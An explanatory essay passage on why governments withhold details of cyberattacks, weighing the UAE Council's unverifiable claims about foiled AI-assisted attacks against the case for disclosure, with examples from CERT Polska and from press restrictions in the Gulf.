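Governments have good reasons to withhold some details. Attackers read reports about themselves, and can learn which of their servers to replace with new rentals and what to change about the methods that got them caught. Analysts who are still watching an intruder may learn more by staying quiet. A foreign partner may also have provided information on condition that the UAE not publish it.

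Publishing details can also help other attackers. The hackers entered the smaller Polish plant through a private mobile network that connects energy sites with the grid operator. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack by this route, and it found that the faulty setting that made the attack possible was common in Poland and probably elsewhere. Its report therefore described a method that other hackers may still be able to use in many places. CERT Polska published the report more than seven months after the attack and included instructions for fixing the problem.

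Victims have their own reasons to keep quiet. A bank that admits to an intrusion may lose customers even if the intruder took nothing, and an energy company that admits to one may attract hackers who want to try again. If companies expect the government to expose them, they may stop reporting attacks, which would leave the national centre with less information.

However, an organisation cannot look for attackers it knows nothing about. The Council can partly solve this by sending confidential alerts to government bodies and companies, which it says it does more than 200 times a day. But those alerts do not help companies that don't receive them, foreign defenders facing the same group, or members of the public who want to know whether their data is safe.

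The Council is reporting on its own work and benefits from announcing that it defeated a dangerous new kind of attack. Because of the secrecy, nobody can check its account, so it risks little by exaggerating. This doesn't mean that it exaggerated. But the public can't tell an accurate account from an inflated one, so secrecy may also deny the Council credit it deserves.

Most of the arguments for secrecy have weakened since the day of the statement. More than nine months later, the attackers have probably replaced their servers and altered their malware. Fear of embarrassing a victim is a reason to withhold its name, but not the number of attacks, the month they happened or a sample of the supposedly AI-built tools. The war and any continuing investigation could justify some further delay, but they are less convincing reasons for publishing nothing at all.

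### Reporting from inside the UAE

Local journalists might have filled some of these gaps, but they work under tight restrictions. The 2021 law that punishes hacking also makes it a crime to spread rumours or false news online. If an employee told a reporter that ransomware got further than the Council admitted, the reporter would need very good proof, because the authorities would judge the story against the official account and could prosecute the reporter for an error.

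Emirati newspapers can still point out what officials leave unsaid. The National's *UAE foils AI-powered terrorist cyberattacks on vital sectors* (2026) reported that the Council had released few details and had not identified the precise targets. This cautious observation is useful, but it falls far short of finding a victim and publishing a different version of events.

Reporting became harder across the Gulf once the war began. Index on Censorship's *The Gulf's war on information* (2026) describes how governments moved quickly to limit coverage of Iranian strikes. In one Kuwaiti television newsroom, journalists left out the sirens that had kept the whole country awake. Because this example is from Kuwait in April, it doesn't explain why reporters in the UAE found out so little in February, though it helps explain why they may have had trouble returning to the story later.

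Outsiders have been able to question some of the UAE's accounts of physical attacks. The German broadcaster DW reported that Bellingcat, an investigative group, had found evidence suggesting that the authorities repeatedly downplayed or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes. This is a reason to be cautious about other official claims of success, although different officials may have made them.

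To test the February statement, a journalist would need help from someone with access to a victim's records, and an employee in the UAE would take a considerable risk by helping.
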